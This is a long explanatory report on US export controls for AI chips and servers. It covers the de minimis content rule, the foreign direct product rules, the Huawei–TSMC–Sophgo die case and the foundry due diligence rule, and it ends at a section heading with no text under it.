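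A product over the limit doesn't necessarily need a licence. The maker next has to classify the whole machine and look up the requirements for that classification. A hospital scanner is usually EAR99, and an EAR99 scanner for an ordinary Chinese hospital needs no licence. BIS lets makers skip the calculation when the foreign product wouldn't need a licence for its destination anyway. So the calculation is often unnecessary for machines close to the limit, and its result for the server is hardly in doubt.

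### Whether a Taiwanese accelerator is US content

Nearly all of this assumes that the chips are US-origin, which is probably false for most of Nvidia's current products. Part 734 uses the term "US-origin" without defining it, and BIS has not published an answer on whether 3A090 chips made in Taiwan qualify. The available texts suggest that they are foreign.

Supplement No. 2 does not count the technology and source code used to design or produce a foreign-made commodity as part of that commodity's content. Nvidia's design work in California therefore adds nothing to the US content of a die made in Taiwan. BIS's online decision tool, *De minimis & Direct Product Rules*, appears to define a non-US-made item simply as one produced outside the United States.

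The closest thing to a ruling is BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of questions and answers. In it, BIS classifies chips that a US company designs in the United States, and that contractors make and assemble abroad with US equipment, as foreign direct products, a category of foreign-produced items. BIS also says that a part caught by an FDP rule does not necessarily bring a larger foreign product under the EAR, and that the maker still has to run the *de minimis* test and the other FDP tests on the larger product. This second answer would make little sense if the part already counted as US-origin content.

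These answers deal with sales to certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted parties, and date from March 2022, seven months before 3A090 existed. They are good evidence of how BIS thinks about origin, but an exporter can't treat them as a decision about a B200.

If BIS regards Taiwanese accelerators as foreign, the US content of the example server falls from 75% to zero. The server is still subject to US law, because the FDP rule for advanced computing covers it because of how it was made. The content test would then have little effect on the most common AI servers and would matter mainly for products with accelerators made in the United States.

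TSMC's dies from Arizona are harder to classify because they have gone to Taiwan for packaging. In the nearest precedent, BIS imposed a record penalty on Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment. The company had argued that its ion implanters were foreign products because they were finished abroad. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS rejected the argument that assembly abroad alone makes a US-origin item foreign. BIS considered how much of the content came from outside the United States but did not specify how much would be enough. Wiggin and Dana, another law firm, concludes that manufacturers must now consider whether goods completed abroad are "foreign" enough for the *de minimis* rule to apply.

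On that reasoning, packaging an Arizona die in Taiwan might not change its US origin. But the package also contains foreign memory, and BIS has not explained how much that matters. Two identical accelerators in one server could therefore have different origins. If two of the server's eight accelerators had Arizona dies and counted as US-origin, the US content would be $60,000 out of $320,000, or 18.75%. With four it would be 37.5%. The server builder would have to know which factory made each die, which datasheets don't show.

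### Products built into other products

A maker also does not count the US parts inside a finished foreign component when it builds that component into another foreign product. Export lawyers call this the second incorporation principle. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as a long-standing but unpublished BIS policy that the agency eventually confirmed in an advisory opinion. The trade law article *United States Re-export Jurisdiction Clarified for Non-U.S. Products* calls the opinion the first written guidance on the principle.

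Suppose a German company builds a $60,000 workstation around a $30,000 accelerator of US origin. A scanner manufacturer buys the workstation and installs it in a scanner that sells for $110,000. If the manufacturer had bought the accelerator directly, the scanner's US content would be 27.3%, which is over the limit for China. Because the accelerator was already part of the workstation, the scanner's US content is zero under the second incorporation principle. The workstation by itself would be 50% US content and subject to the EAR if someone shipped it to China.

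The principle applies only if the first company completed a discrete product. An auditor can look for evidence that the workstation had its own part number and price, and that other customers bought it. Without such evidence, the workstation may have been only an enclosure for the accelerator.

A sensible reason for the principle is that a scanner manufacturer often cannot find out what is inside a supplier's component, let alone what each part cost. But the accelerator is just as useful for AI after being incorporated twice, and the calculation does not account for how easily someone could remove it.

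### Cases with no minimum

BIS has removed the threshold for some products, so any amount of the specified US content brings them under US export rules. Section 734.4 applies this to certain encryption and jet engine technology, to military goods containing certain cameras, and to foreign products with US military or satellite parts when bound for D:5 countries. Neither 3A090 nor 4A090 is listed in any of these cases.

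One case covers foreign-made computers above a set performance level that contain US-origin chips classified under 3A001, other than memory, and are going to a group of countries that includes China. An accelerator classified under 3A090 does not trigger it, but one under 3A001.z might, as might another chip in the same server. The performance level is set in Adjusted Peak Performance, an old measure based on 64-bit arithmetic that is a poor guide to performance on AI work.

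A foreign maker that uses a US-origin board in 5A002 can apply the 10% and 25% limits only if BIS has authorised the board for ENC, the licence exception for encryption products. This condition does not apply to boards in 5A992. Since some accelerator boards are in 5A002.z and others in 5A992.z, a maker should check the board's code before calculating the US content.

In December 2024, BIS removed the threshold for many chipmaking machines. The change covers two groups of foreign-made equipment:

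- Listed advanced machines going to Macau or a D:5 country, if they contain a US-origin chip from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list. Shipments that BIS exempts from the underlying licence requirement are excluded.
- Other listed chipmaking equipment containing such a chip, if it is going to a company with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List. This also applies to a factory in Macau or a D:5 country if the seller knows that it will use the equipment to make advanced logic or memory chips.

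Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply with these provisions. BIS argued that the machines contain essential components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without US technology. A $500 controller chip in a $50 million etching machine is 0.001% of the machine's value, far too little to bring it under the EAR by the ordinary calculation, but after the change that chip alone can do so.

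BIS can also defer to another government's controls. It has removed the threshold for one type of lithography equipment used to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine also controls it. Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

### The see-through clause

The November 2026 control on remote computing is in part 744, which makers do not consider when they identify controlled content. Without a special provision, this would have left a large gap. For example, a German company might put US-origin accelerators into servers and sell the servers to a data centre in Japan that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Accelerators need no licence for Japan as a destination, so the servers would have no controlled content, even though accelerators make up 75% of their value.

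BIS closed this gap with what Morrison Foerster calls a "see-through" provision. A US-origin accelerator remains covered even when built into or mixed with a foreign product. A company that reexports or transfers the product cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule if there is "knowledge" of the prohibited data centre use. In the example, the German company needs a licence if it has that knowledge of the rentals, whatever the product's percentage of US content.

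Morrison Foerster adds that the knowledge can arise at any point in the supply chain. It is unclear how this applies to a reseller who lacks that knowledge when an earlier supplier had it. Until BIS clarifies this, the reseller has good reason to ask suppliers what they know and to keep the answers.

The clause is narrow. It does not affect a hospital scanner, a data centre below the computing threshold or a server full of H20s. It applies to US-origin items, so control of accelerators made in Taiwan still depends on the FDP rule. But it covers the use that BIS worries about most without making every manufacturer trace every American part.

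### How the calculation goes wrong

Most errors come from the prices used. BIS values the US part at its fair market price in the country where the foreign product is made, and the finished product at its fair market price where it is sold. These are usually what the maker paid for the part and what the buyer paid for the product. If the companies are related and the price between them is artificially low, the maker has to use what an unrelated customer would pay. The maker may use past or projected values but may not depreciate them.

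The $110,000 scanner with a $30,000 accelerator has a true US content of 27.3%. Any of these errors would put it below the limit for China:

| Error | Apparent US content | What an auditor would compare |
|---|---|---|
| A related supplier charges $25,000 for the accelerator | 22.7% | Invoices to unrelated customers in the same country |
| The maker writes the accelerator down to $15,000 in its accounts | 13.6% | The stock ledger and the original invoice |
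| The maker includes a $20,000 service contract in the scanner's value | 23.1% | The sales contract and the price list |

Bundling can also dilute the percentage. If a dealer sells the $320,000 server with $700,000 of storage and cooling equipment and treats everything as one product, the accelerators appear to be 23.5% of the value. An auditor would ask whether customers can buy the server separately and whether it works without the other equipment. If so, there seems to be little reason to include that equipment in the total value.

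Software counts as "bundled" only if it travels with a product and is configured for it, though it need not be installed yet. The *de minimis* relief for bundled software covers only EAR99 programs and those controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. The maker has to assess any other US program separately, and a US program shipped on its own gets no relief. A company that works out the percentage for a server and then emails the customer a US driver package has to check the server and the package as separate exports.

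Another mistake is to calculate the percentage correctly but apply it to spare parts and loose cards. If a scanner goes to China with one card installed and three more in a box, the installed card may be *de minimis*, but the three loose ones need their own licences. A replacement card that the maker sends a year later also needs its own licence. An auditor can find this mistake by comparing the packing list with the bill of materials, which lists the parts in one finished machine.

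Over a longer period, a count of the cards may be more informative than the price records. If a manufacturer bought 500 accelerators, shipped 400 scanners with one card each and has 60 cards in its stockroom, it should be able to explain what happened to the other 40. Repairs and returns may account for them, but if they don't, the concern is possible diversion rather than valuation.

A hardware maker's *de minimis* calculation is hard to audit because the maker does not have to report it to BIS. A company that wants to use the rule for technology must first file a report and wait 30 days in case BIS has questions. The specific duty in section 734.4 to keep a record of the calculation method also covers only software and technology. A scanner manufacturer can therefore decide by itself that its product is outside US export rules, and an inspector two years later may find no worksheet. A careful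 company will keep one anyway, with the invoices, the destination and the date of the rules it used.

### Whether the threshold should be zero

Before March 1987, the rules covered foreign products with any US content, according to a BIS notice in the Federal Register (2008). Returning to that system for accelerators would be reasonable. An accelerator's danger does not depend on the price of the machine around it, yet a percentage test is less likely to cover a more expensive machine. A zero threshold would also remove the valuation problems, and BIS already uses one for chipmaking equipment.

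The burden would fall mostly on companies that have nothing to do with AI data centres. A scanner manufacturer would have to trace the origin of every accelerator, and perhaps every chip, through suppliers who may not know it. Many would find it simpler to buy non-American parts. BIS acknowledged this pressure to "design out" US components in the 2008 notice. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), a trade body for US chip companies, asked the Commerce Department to assess how far export controls cause it. SIA was commenting on the rules for chip factories and has an obvious commercial interest, but the incentive to avoid US parts is real.

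The gain would be small at present. Servers with US-origin accelerators usually have far more than 25% US content, and the FDP rule covers servers with Taiwanese accelerators. That leaves products such as scanners, which would be an expensive way to smuggle accelerators. At the 25% limit, a buyer in China would have to buy a $120,000 scanner to get one $30,000 accelerator. Getting 758 H100s this way, enough to exceed the remote computing threshold, would cost about $91 million for $23 million worth of accelerators, minus whatever the buyer could recover by reselling the scanners.

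A zero threshold would make the scanner subject to the EAR, but that would not stop those sales by itself, because an EAR99 scanner needs no licence for an ordinary hospital in China. BIS would also have to create a licence requirement for scanners. It did not have this problem with chipmaking equipment, because the machines were already on the control list.

For now, a zero threshold tied to a known use, as in the see-through clause, achieves more for the burden it imposes than one that covers every product with an American chip. This could change when Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona opens. If an accelerator's die and package both came from Arizona, the case for treating it as US-origin would be much stronger, and foreign manufacturers would have to count it as US content.

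## Testing a foreign-made product by how it was made

A server with no US-origin parts can still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product (FDP) rules. Until February 2022, some of these rules were in a general prohibition and others were in a footnote to the Entity List. BIS (2022) moved them into section 734.9 to clarify that they determine whether an item is subject to the EAR.

The section contains about a dozen versions of the rule. Each has a product scope, which depends on how the item was made and often on its classification, and a second scope, which depends on the destination, the buyer or the use. An item is subject to the EAR only if it falls within both.

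### From a blueprint to a chip

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table comparing versions of the rule, defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using technology or software. If a company builds an inspection machine from a US blueprint, the machine is the direct product of the blueprint, but a chip that a factory makes with that machine is not, because it is one step further removed.

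BIS also covers the chip under section 734.9, which extends the rules to the output of a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is a direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment that is essential to production, including testing equipment, so one inspection machine on a line of several hundred can bring the plant's output under the rules.

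The machine can be made outside the United States. One that an American company builds in Singapore from its own US designs still counts. Disk drives can fall under the rules in the same way as chips, and BIS penalised Seagate for selling them to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

### The advanced computing rule

Paragraph (h) of section 734.9 sets out this test for accelerators. It requires that the maker used technology or software under one of 27 listed codes, or a plant or essential machine that is a direct product of such technology or software. The codes come from the electronics, computer and telecommunications categories of the control list. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the November 2024 text, listed 19 of them, and the eight added later are all in electronics.

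Several of the codes cover ordinary software and technology. For example, exporters can send items under 3D991 and 3E991 to most countries without a licence. Almost any modern chip probably meets this part of the test.

The requirement on the finished item's code excludes more products than the test's other conditions do. The item must be in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the seven .z paragraphs for hardware; the two .z paragraphs for software don't count. All of 3A090 is included, so a stack of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix makes in South Korea and sells separately is probably subject to the EAR.

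The list also includes technology for developing or producing 3A090 and 4A090 items, so a chip design can itself be a foreign direct product. BIS adds a provision for technology for producing a mask, wafer or die when the company that develops it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. If a Chinese company uses listed US software to design an accelerator and sends the design file to a foundry in Taiwan, the file can be subject to the EAR before the foundry has made anything. This matters in cases such as the Huawei dies made at TSMC.

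The last element, the destination, is met if the seller has "knowledge" that the item is going to any location worldwide, so it restricts very little. In November 2024, the rule covered only items going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from countries also in the partner groups A:5 or A:6, and items for companies with a parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, widened this to the whole world.

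The change affected a B200 server built in Taiwan as follows, assuming that it meets the product scope:

| Buyer | November 2024 text | Text after the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Covered | Covered |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Covered | Covered |
| A Malaysian-owned data centre | Not covered | Covered |
| A German university | Not covered | Covered |

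The German university's server needs no licence for Germany, so the change matters little to the university until it wants to send the server elsewhere. The change matters more in the Malaysian case. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and calls the combination "a major development". Without that scope, the new licence requirement for Malaysia would have applied mainly to servers shipped from the United States or of US origin, and a server builder in Taiwan could have sold to the Malaysian-owned data centre without coming under the EAR. The worldwide control on remote computing would have had a similar gap.

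The November rule also ended the uncertainty that Morrison Foerster describes over which parts of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule were still valid. A company reviewing a shipment from the period of uncertainty should record which text it relied on and why.

The worldwide scope also seems to have made one exception pointless. The 2024 text covered a component going to an otherwise uncovered country if the buyer would build it into a product bound for a covered country, unless that product was EAR99. A German company could therefore buy Taiwanese accelerators for EAR99 scanners it planned to sell in China, and the rule did not cover the accelerators. BIS has kept the EAR99 wording, but the rule now covers an accelerator shipped to Germany on its own, whatever the company plans to do with it.

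### How the other versions differ

The versions most relevant to accelerators and the factories that make them are these:

| Version | Finished item | Destination, buyer or use | Can a chip inside bring in the whole product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, (h) | 3A090, 4A090, seven hardware .z paragraphs and some related technology | Anywhere | No |
| Supercomputer, (i) | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau, or parts for one | No |
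| Entity List Footnote 1, (e)(1) | Any item | Huawei and listed affiliates | No |
| Entity List Footnote 4, (e)(2) | Any item | Other listed organisations, many of them in supercomputing or AI chips | No |
| Entity List Footnote 5, (e)(3) | Listed chipmaking equipment | Listed companies, or anyone at an advanced chip factory in Macau or a D:5 country | Yes |
| Chipmaking equipment, (k) | A different, shorter list of advanced machines | Macau or a D:5 country | Yes |

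Other versions cover military and space items, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and an older one covers items under national security controls.

"Any item" in the table means any item that meets the production test. The versions that cover "any item" matter for chips that don't meet the thresholds. Nvidia's H20 is outside 3A090, so the advanced computing version does not cover an H20 made in Taiwan. The Footnote 4 version covers it if the buyer is a Footnote 4 company, and the supercomputer version covers it if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. If an ordinary Chinese retailer wants the chip for its website, the chip may fall outside all of these versions.

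BIS can now deal with such gaps one company at a time by notifying a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence. An official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. This power is not in the November 2024 text.

The Entity List and supercomputer versions depend heavily on what the seller knows about later transactions. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of questions and answers about the Huawei version, gives the example of a company that makes wafers and sells them to a separate chip manufacturer. The company needs a licence to ship the wafers to the manufacturer if they meet the production test and it has "knowledge" that Huawei is a party to the transaction in the finished chips. The same applies if Huawei is buying a larger assembly that contains the chips. Either the wafer maker or the manufacturer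 can apply for the licence. The rule also covers unfinished wafers, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving the last steps to someone else.

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List versions of the foreign direct product rule to foreign companies in which listed companies own 50% or more, but it then suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. That date has passed, so anyone selling to a listed company's subsidiary needs to check whether BIS renewed the suspension.

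### Equipment that contains a chip

Suppose a South Korean company designs a dry-etching machine, builds it with Korean equipment and sells it to a chip factory in China. The machine has no US parts, and the company used no listed US technology. The machine's control board contains a chip worth a few dollars. A foundry in Taiwan made the chip and inspected the wafer on equipment built from a US blueprint.

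Until December 2024, the etching machine would have been outside the FDP rules for chipmaking equipment. BIS then extended the product scope to listed machines that contain an item made in a plant with US-derived essential equipment. In the example, the blueprint was used to make the inspection machine, which helped make the controller chip in the etching machine. The etching machine is therefore subject to the EAR when it goes to China.

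The chip does not have to be advanced or connected with AI, and BIS sets no minimum value for it. The agency also counts assembly, packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, so the result would be the same if the foundry had no US-derived equipment but a packaging company tested the chip on an American tester. A chipmaking machine contains many chips, and its manufacturer would have to show that none of them came from a plant with US-derived equipment.

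The contents test covers foreign chips and complements the removal of the *de minimis* threshold, which deals with US-origin chips in the same machines. If a toolmaker replaces an American controller chip with a Taiwanese one, the machine is probably still subject to US export rules.

The test applies only to listed machines going to the destinations or companies in the table. The licence requirement also excludes some shipments from countries on a separate list, which includes Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, six weeks after the December rule took effect, BIS amended and clarified it and took public comments until 14 March. The Footnote 5 row of BIS's December 2024 comparison table covers only the listed companies. By April 2026, the regulation's text also covered anyone at an advanced chip factory in Macau or a D:5 country, so an unlisted company cannot buy the equipment freely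 for such a factory.

An etching machine can be subject to the EAR because it contains a chip worth a few dollars. BIS did not add this contents test to the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, so eight B200s do not automatically make a server subject to the EAR.

### Four products put through the test

The table applies the advanced computing version to four products:

| Product | Likely link to US technology | Code | Covered? |
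|---|---|---|---|
| B200 made in Taiwan | Nvidia's design and the foundry's machines | 3A090.a | Yes |
| B200 server assembled in Malaysia | Nvidia's board designs and test software | 4A090.a | Almost certainly |
| Encryption appliance with one B200, built in Germany | Technology or machines used by the German maker | 5A002.z | Probably |
| Huawei Ascend 910C designed and made in China | Design software or the foundry's machines | 3A090.a | Probably |

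The B200 clearly qualifies, on two grounds. Nvidia's design is listed technology subject to the EAR, and TSMC uses US machines to make the chip. Even if TSMC replaced all those machines, the chip would still be a direct product of Nvidia's design.

The server has to meet the test separately from its parts, in line with BIS's guidance on parts and larger products under the Entity List versions. The production test therefore applies to the work in Malaysia as well as in Taiwan. The server meets it if the builder uses Nvidia's designs for the main board, or listed US software or test equipment. A complete eight-chip board from Nvidia, which many builders buy, is already classified under 4A090.

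In theory, a builder could buy loose accelerators and design and assemble the rest of the server without any listed US technology or equipment. The server might then fall outside the advanced computing rule, and it would have no US-origin content if BIS regards Taiwanese chips as foreign. This would be hard to do with a machine that has to work closely with Nvidia's hardware and software, and the accelerators would still need any licence required to ship them to Malaysia. This gap in the text is probably small in practice, and BIS could close it with the wording it already uses for etching machines.

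The encryption appliance can meet the test only because the B200 puts it in 5A002.z, since plain 5A002 is not on the list of finished items. The German maker still has to check how it made the appliance, but ordinary electronics manufacturing has many possible links to the 27 codes. An EAR99 hospital scanner with the same accelerator is outside this version, however it was made, because EAR99 is not on the list. The Footnote 4 version could cover the scanner if it were going to a Footnote 4 company.

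The rule applies to foreign-made items anywhere outside the United States, so it can cover the Ascend chip even though the chip has no American designer and may never leave China. Outside estimates put the 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 12,500, well above the 3A090.a threshold. How the chip was produced is less certain. Chinese foundries installed many US machines before the controls of October 2022, and Chinese designers have long used US software, but a buyer usually can't establish which machines and programs were used for a particular chip.

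Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned industry that using Chinese advanced chips, including certain Ascend models, risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. The warning covers use because the EAR also prohibits using an item with knowledge that an earlier transfer was illegal. If a Chinese foundry transferred the chips to Huawei without a required licence, a data centre in another country could break US law by running them. The threat is probably more effective against that data centre, which may want Nvidia's chips in future, than against a buyer in China that cannot get them.

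### What a server maker can know

A server maker knows which accelerators it bought and usually which company designed them. It may learn from the designer's annual report which foundry made them. It is unlikely to know which inspection machine the foundry used or which company wrote the tester's software, and foundries have commercial reasons to keep this secret.

BIS offers a voluntary form, the *Model Certification for Purposes of the FDP Rule*, to help with the problem. Any company in a supply chain can use it to give a customer a signed statement that an item is subject to the EAR if a later sale falls within the scope of particular FDP versions. The signer must be an official specifically authorized to certify the document. A server maker can ask its board supplier for a certificate, and the board supplier can ask the chip supplier for one. Several companies working on one product can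 sign a single certificate, and anyone who relies on it must keep it.

The statement rests on the signatory's "knowledge", and the form has no space to name the foundry, the packaging company or the equipment. A supplier that poorly understands its own suppliers can therefore sign an incorrect statement in good faith and pass the mistake on to everyone further down the chain. BIS does not regard the certificate as a substitute for checking warning signs or finding out about the customer.

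The form also only lets a supplier confirm that an item would be covered. There is no matching form for an item that would not be. Because suppliers do not have to provide a certificate, a missing one is no evidence that the item is outside the EAR.

The form current in August 2026 was also out of date. It still listed the narrower destinations for the advanced computing rule and omitted the Footnote 5 and chipmaking equipment versions. A Taiwanese supplier that copied it word for word would have certified nothing about an ordinary sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre, although the regulation covered that sale. BIS allows companies to add to the form, and a careful supplier will replace the old wording with the current scope.

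The certificate adds fairly little for an accelerator server. A server maker that buys Nvidia chips can assume that they are covered, and it is safer to assume the same of the finished server unless there is solid evidence against it. The certificate is more useful for ordinary parts going to companies on the Entity List. A fan controller or power supply may or may not have been made with US-derived equipment, and its classification code doesn't show which. A supplier's statement may be the best evidence the seller can get for these parts.

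### The argument over the rule's reach

The main objection to the FDP rules is that they are extraterritorial. In the etching machine example, a South Korean company sells a Korean machine to a Chinese customer. No American takes part, nothing passes through the United States, and South Korea may allow the sale. Countries usually base claims to regulate conduct abroad on where something happens or the nationality of the people involved, but the FDP rules are based on how the product was made, which here includes a blueprint three steps back in the machine's history.

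BIS expects companies to comply with both US rules and foreign law, which can conflict. In January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce issued rules that let it forbid Chinese companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. A Chinese subsidiary of a foreign toolmaker could therefore face a US licence requirement and a Chinese order to ignore it.

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the idea to AI model weights. Its FDP version treated a foreign data centre's accelerators as the factory equipment and the trained model as the product. A model trained in France on covered chips could have become subject to the EAR wherever its owner sent it. In November 2026 BIS removed the classification code that this version depended on.

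BIS defends the FDP rules in its December 2024 preamble by noting that many manufacturers of advanced chips outside the United States rely on US software, technology or tools. It also describes the rules as targeted at specific combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. Congress authorised controls on items subject to US jurisdiction that could add to another country's military potential. On this view, a company that chooses to build its product with American tools accepts the conditions attached to them. This argument is stronger for a foundry that bought US machines than for the Korean toolmaker, which only bought a chip.

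The other objection, a practical one, is that applying US jurisdiction to products made with US tools gives companies a reason to find different tools, just as the *de minimis* rule gives them a reason to avoid US parts. If they switched, American toolmakers would lose sales, and BIS would lose influence over factories that no longer needed US tools.

The usual reply is that few advanced production lines can do without US technology. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a US-based subsidiary of Siemens supply most of the design software for advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, also US companies, are among the main suppliers of machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers on a wafer. Even ASML, the Dutch company that makes all extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, gets the light source for those machines from its subsidiary in San Diego.

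The rule's structure makes it even harder to avoid. A scanner manufacturer can get below the *de minimis* limit by replacing some of its US parts, but a foundry that replaces 90% of its US-derived machines is still covered by the FDP rule if one essential machine remains. To escape the rule, it would have to rebuild the whole line and work only for designers who also avoid listed US technology. For a foundry outside China, losing access to American machines, spare parts and software would probably cost far more than losing some Chinese customers, so it also has a strong reason to comply.

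That reply shows that the rule is effective for now. It does not answer the objection about legitimacy, because dependence on US tools lets Washington impose its rules on people who had no say in them. The exclusion for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands suggests that BIS finds this objection partly persuasive, or at least prefers allied governments to do the controlling when they are willing. The exclusion is a sensible compromise because an allied government can inspect its own toolmakers, which BIS cannot do on its own authority.

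The reply is also weaker for China than for Taiwan or South Korea. BIS itself says that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades and have required domestic companies to put significant resources into it. So China already wanted to replace American tools, and the FDP rules increase the reward for succeeding. An Ascend chip designed with Chinese software and made, packaged and tested without US-derived equipment would be outside the rules in any country where Huawei sold it.

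## Checking the chip designer before the chip leaves the factory

TSMC made many of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in Taiwan, on production lines that the FDP rules cover, and delivered them to a customer other than Huawei. At this stage an accelerator is a bare die on a wafer, with no memory or board attached, and only a few companies can make one. BIS created a check at the foundry in January 2025, three months after the press reported the deliveries.

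### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended the FDP rules so that foundries using US technology needed a licence to make chips for the company, and TSMC stopped supplying it. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's newest accelerators and found an Ascend 910B die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Analysts can usually identify the foundry from markings on the die and from the size and spacing of its transistors, which they measure with an electron microscope.

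Bicheno (2024) reports in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* that TSMC informed the US authorities after it learned of the finding. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Chinascope, summarising a French radio report, writes that the chips Sophgo had ordered were consistent with those in the 910B, and that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

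The estimates of how many dies reached Huawei are second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which government officials put the number at more than 2 million. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* cites analysts who estimate nearly 3 million.

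Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. At an estimated TPP of 12,500 each, a million 910Cs would have as much computing power on paper as about 790,000 H100s. Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory for them. The think tank thought Huawei probably had enough, because news of the planned US memory controls leaked in August 2024 and BIS did not impose them until December.

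Particle News cites a target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, which would take 1.2 million dies. At that rate, the stockpile of 2 million dies could last Huawei around 20 months, even without any dies from Chinese foundries.

In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List as one of 16 companies in China and Singapore. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Notebookcheck writes that TSMC received a $1 billion fine, but the figure seems to come from April 2025 press reports about a possible penalty, not from a BIS announcement.

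TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025, and the chip again contained TSMC dies. TSMC replied that they were the same kind of die as in October 2024 and not a newer product. That is consistent with Huawei using up old stock, though a teardown can't show when a die was delivered.

### Why legal coverage did not stop it

TSMC needed a licence for these dies because they were for Huawei, and separately because of their speed. Half of the 910C's estimated TPP is about 6,250, so a single die exceeds the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a. A die over that limit needed a licence for any customer in China, including Sophgo.

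A foundry relies on its customer to say who will use the chip and how fast it is. If either answer is false, the foundry can ship a controlled die as an ordinary one without recognising that the FDP rule applies to the transaction. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes how hard foundries find it to determine the right code for the chips they make.

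BIS had tried to help in October 2023 with a warning sign known as Red Flag 19. It told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its performance. In the preamble to the January 2025 rule, BIS explained why this had failed:

- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the 3A090 limits, and the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them.
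- A customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company combine it with others in one package.
- A foundry's contract might forbid it to examine the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.

BIS therefore turned to things that a factory can measure for itself.

### The presumption and the ways around it

The January 2025 rule, often called the foundry due diligence rule, applies to "front-end fabricators", which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package and test the chips. When one of these companies ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. "Advanced" means made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, which includes most modern phone processors.

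The presumption also makes the chip subject to the advanced computing FDP rule. The presumption mostly affects shipments from a foundry to a packaging company or designer, because it does not apply to finished computers and boards in 4A090 and some related codes.

The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption. The first has two versions and the other two share a transistor test, so it is easiest to set them out by who vouches for the chip:

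| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| An approved designer | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a list |
| An authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or partner groups A:1 or A:5, no location or parent in D:5 or Macau, and agreement to the foundry's reports |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself outside D:5 and Macau, and the transistor count is below the limit |
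| An approved packaging company | It is on a BIS list, and the transistor count is below the limit |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Approval does not exempt their chips from export controls. Nvidia's B200, for example, is still in 3A090.a, and Nvidia classifies it that way. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an approved or authorised designer must still supply a datasheet or other statement that the chip is below the 3A090.a limits. BIS accepts these companies' statements.

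The transistor test does not require the design file:

Approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process can make × die area in square millimetres

The foundry knows both numbers. For a package with several dies, it adds up their transistor counts. The total must be below 30 billion. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's preamble gives no figure for 2028, but the 2027 limit presumably continues.

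Suppose a foundry makes a 300-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. The count is 27 billion, which passes. If a packaging company combines two of these dies, the count is 54 billion and the package fails. This is why BIS wants the statement from whoever does the packaging.

For authorised designers, the foundry must also report to BIS every quarter, giving the designer's name, a contact, the products and the quantities sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025. The foundry also completes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer appears to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before shipping.

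No such report was required when a designer relied on the transistor count. Chinese companies could use that route, so BIS received the least information about the kind of customer that had caused the problem.

### What BIS closed in November 2026

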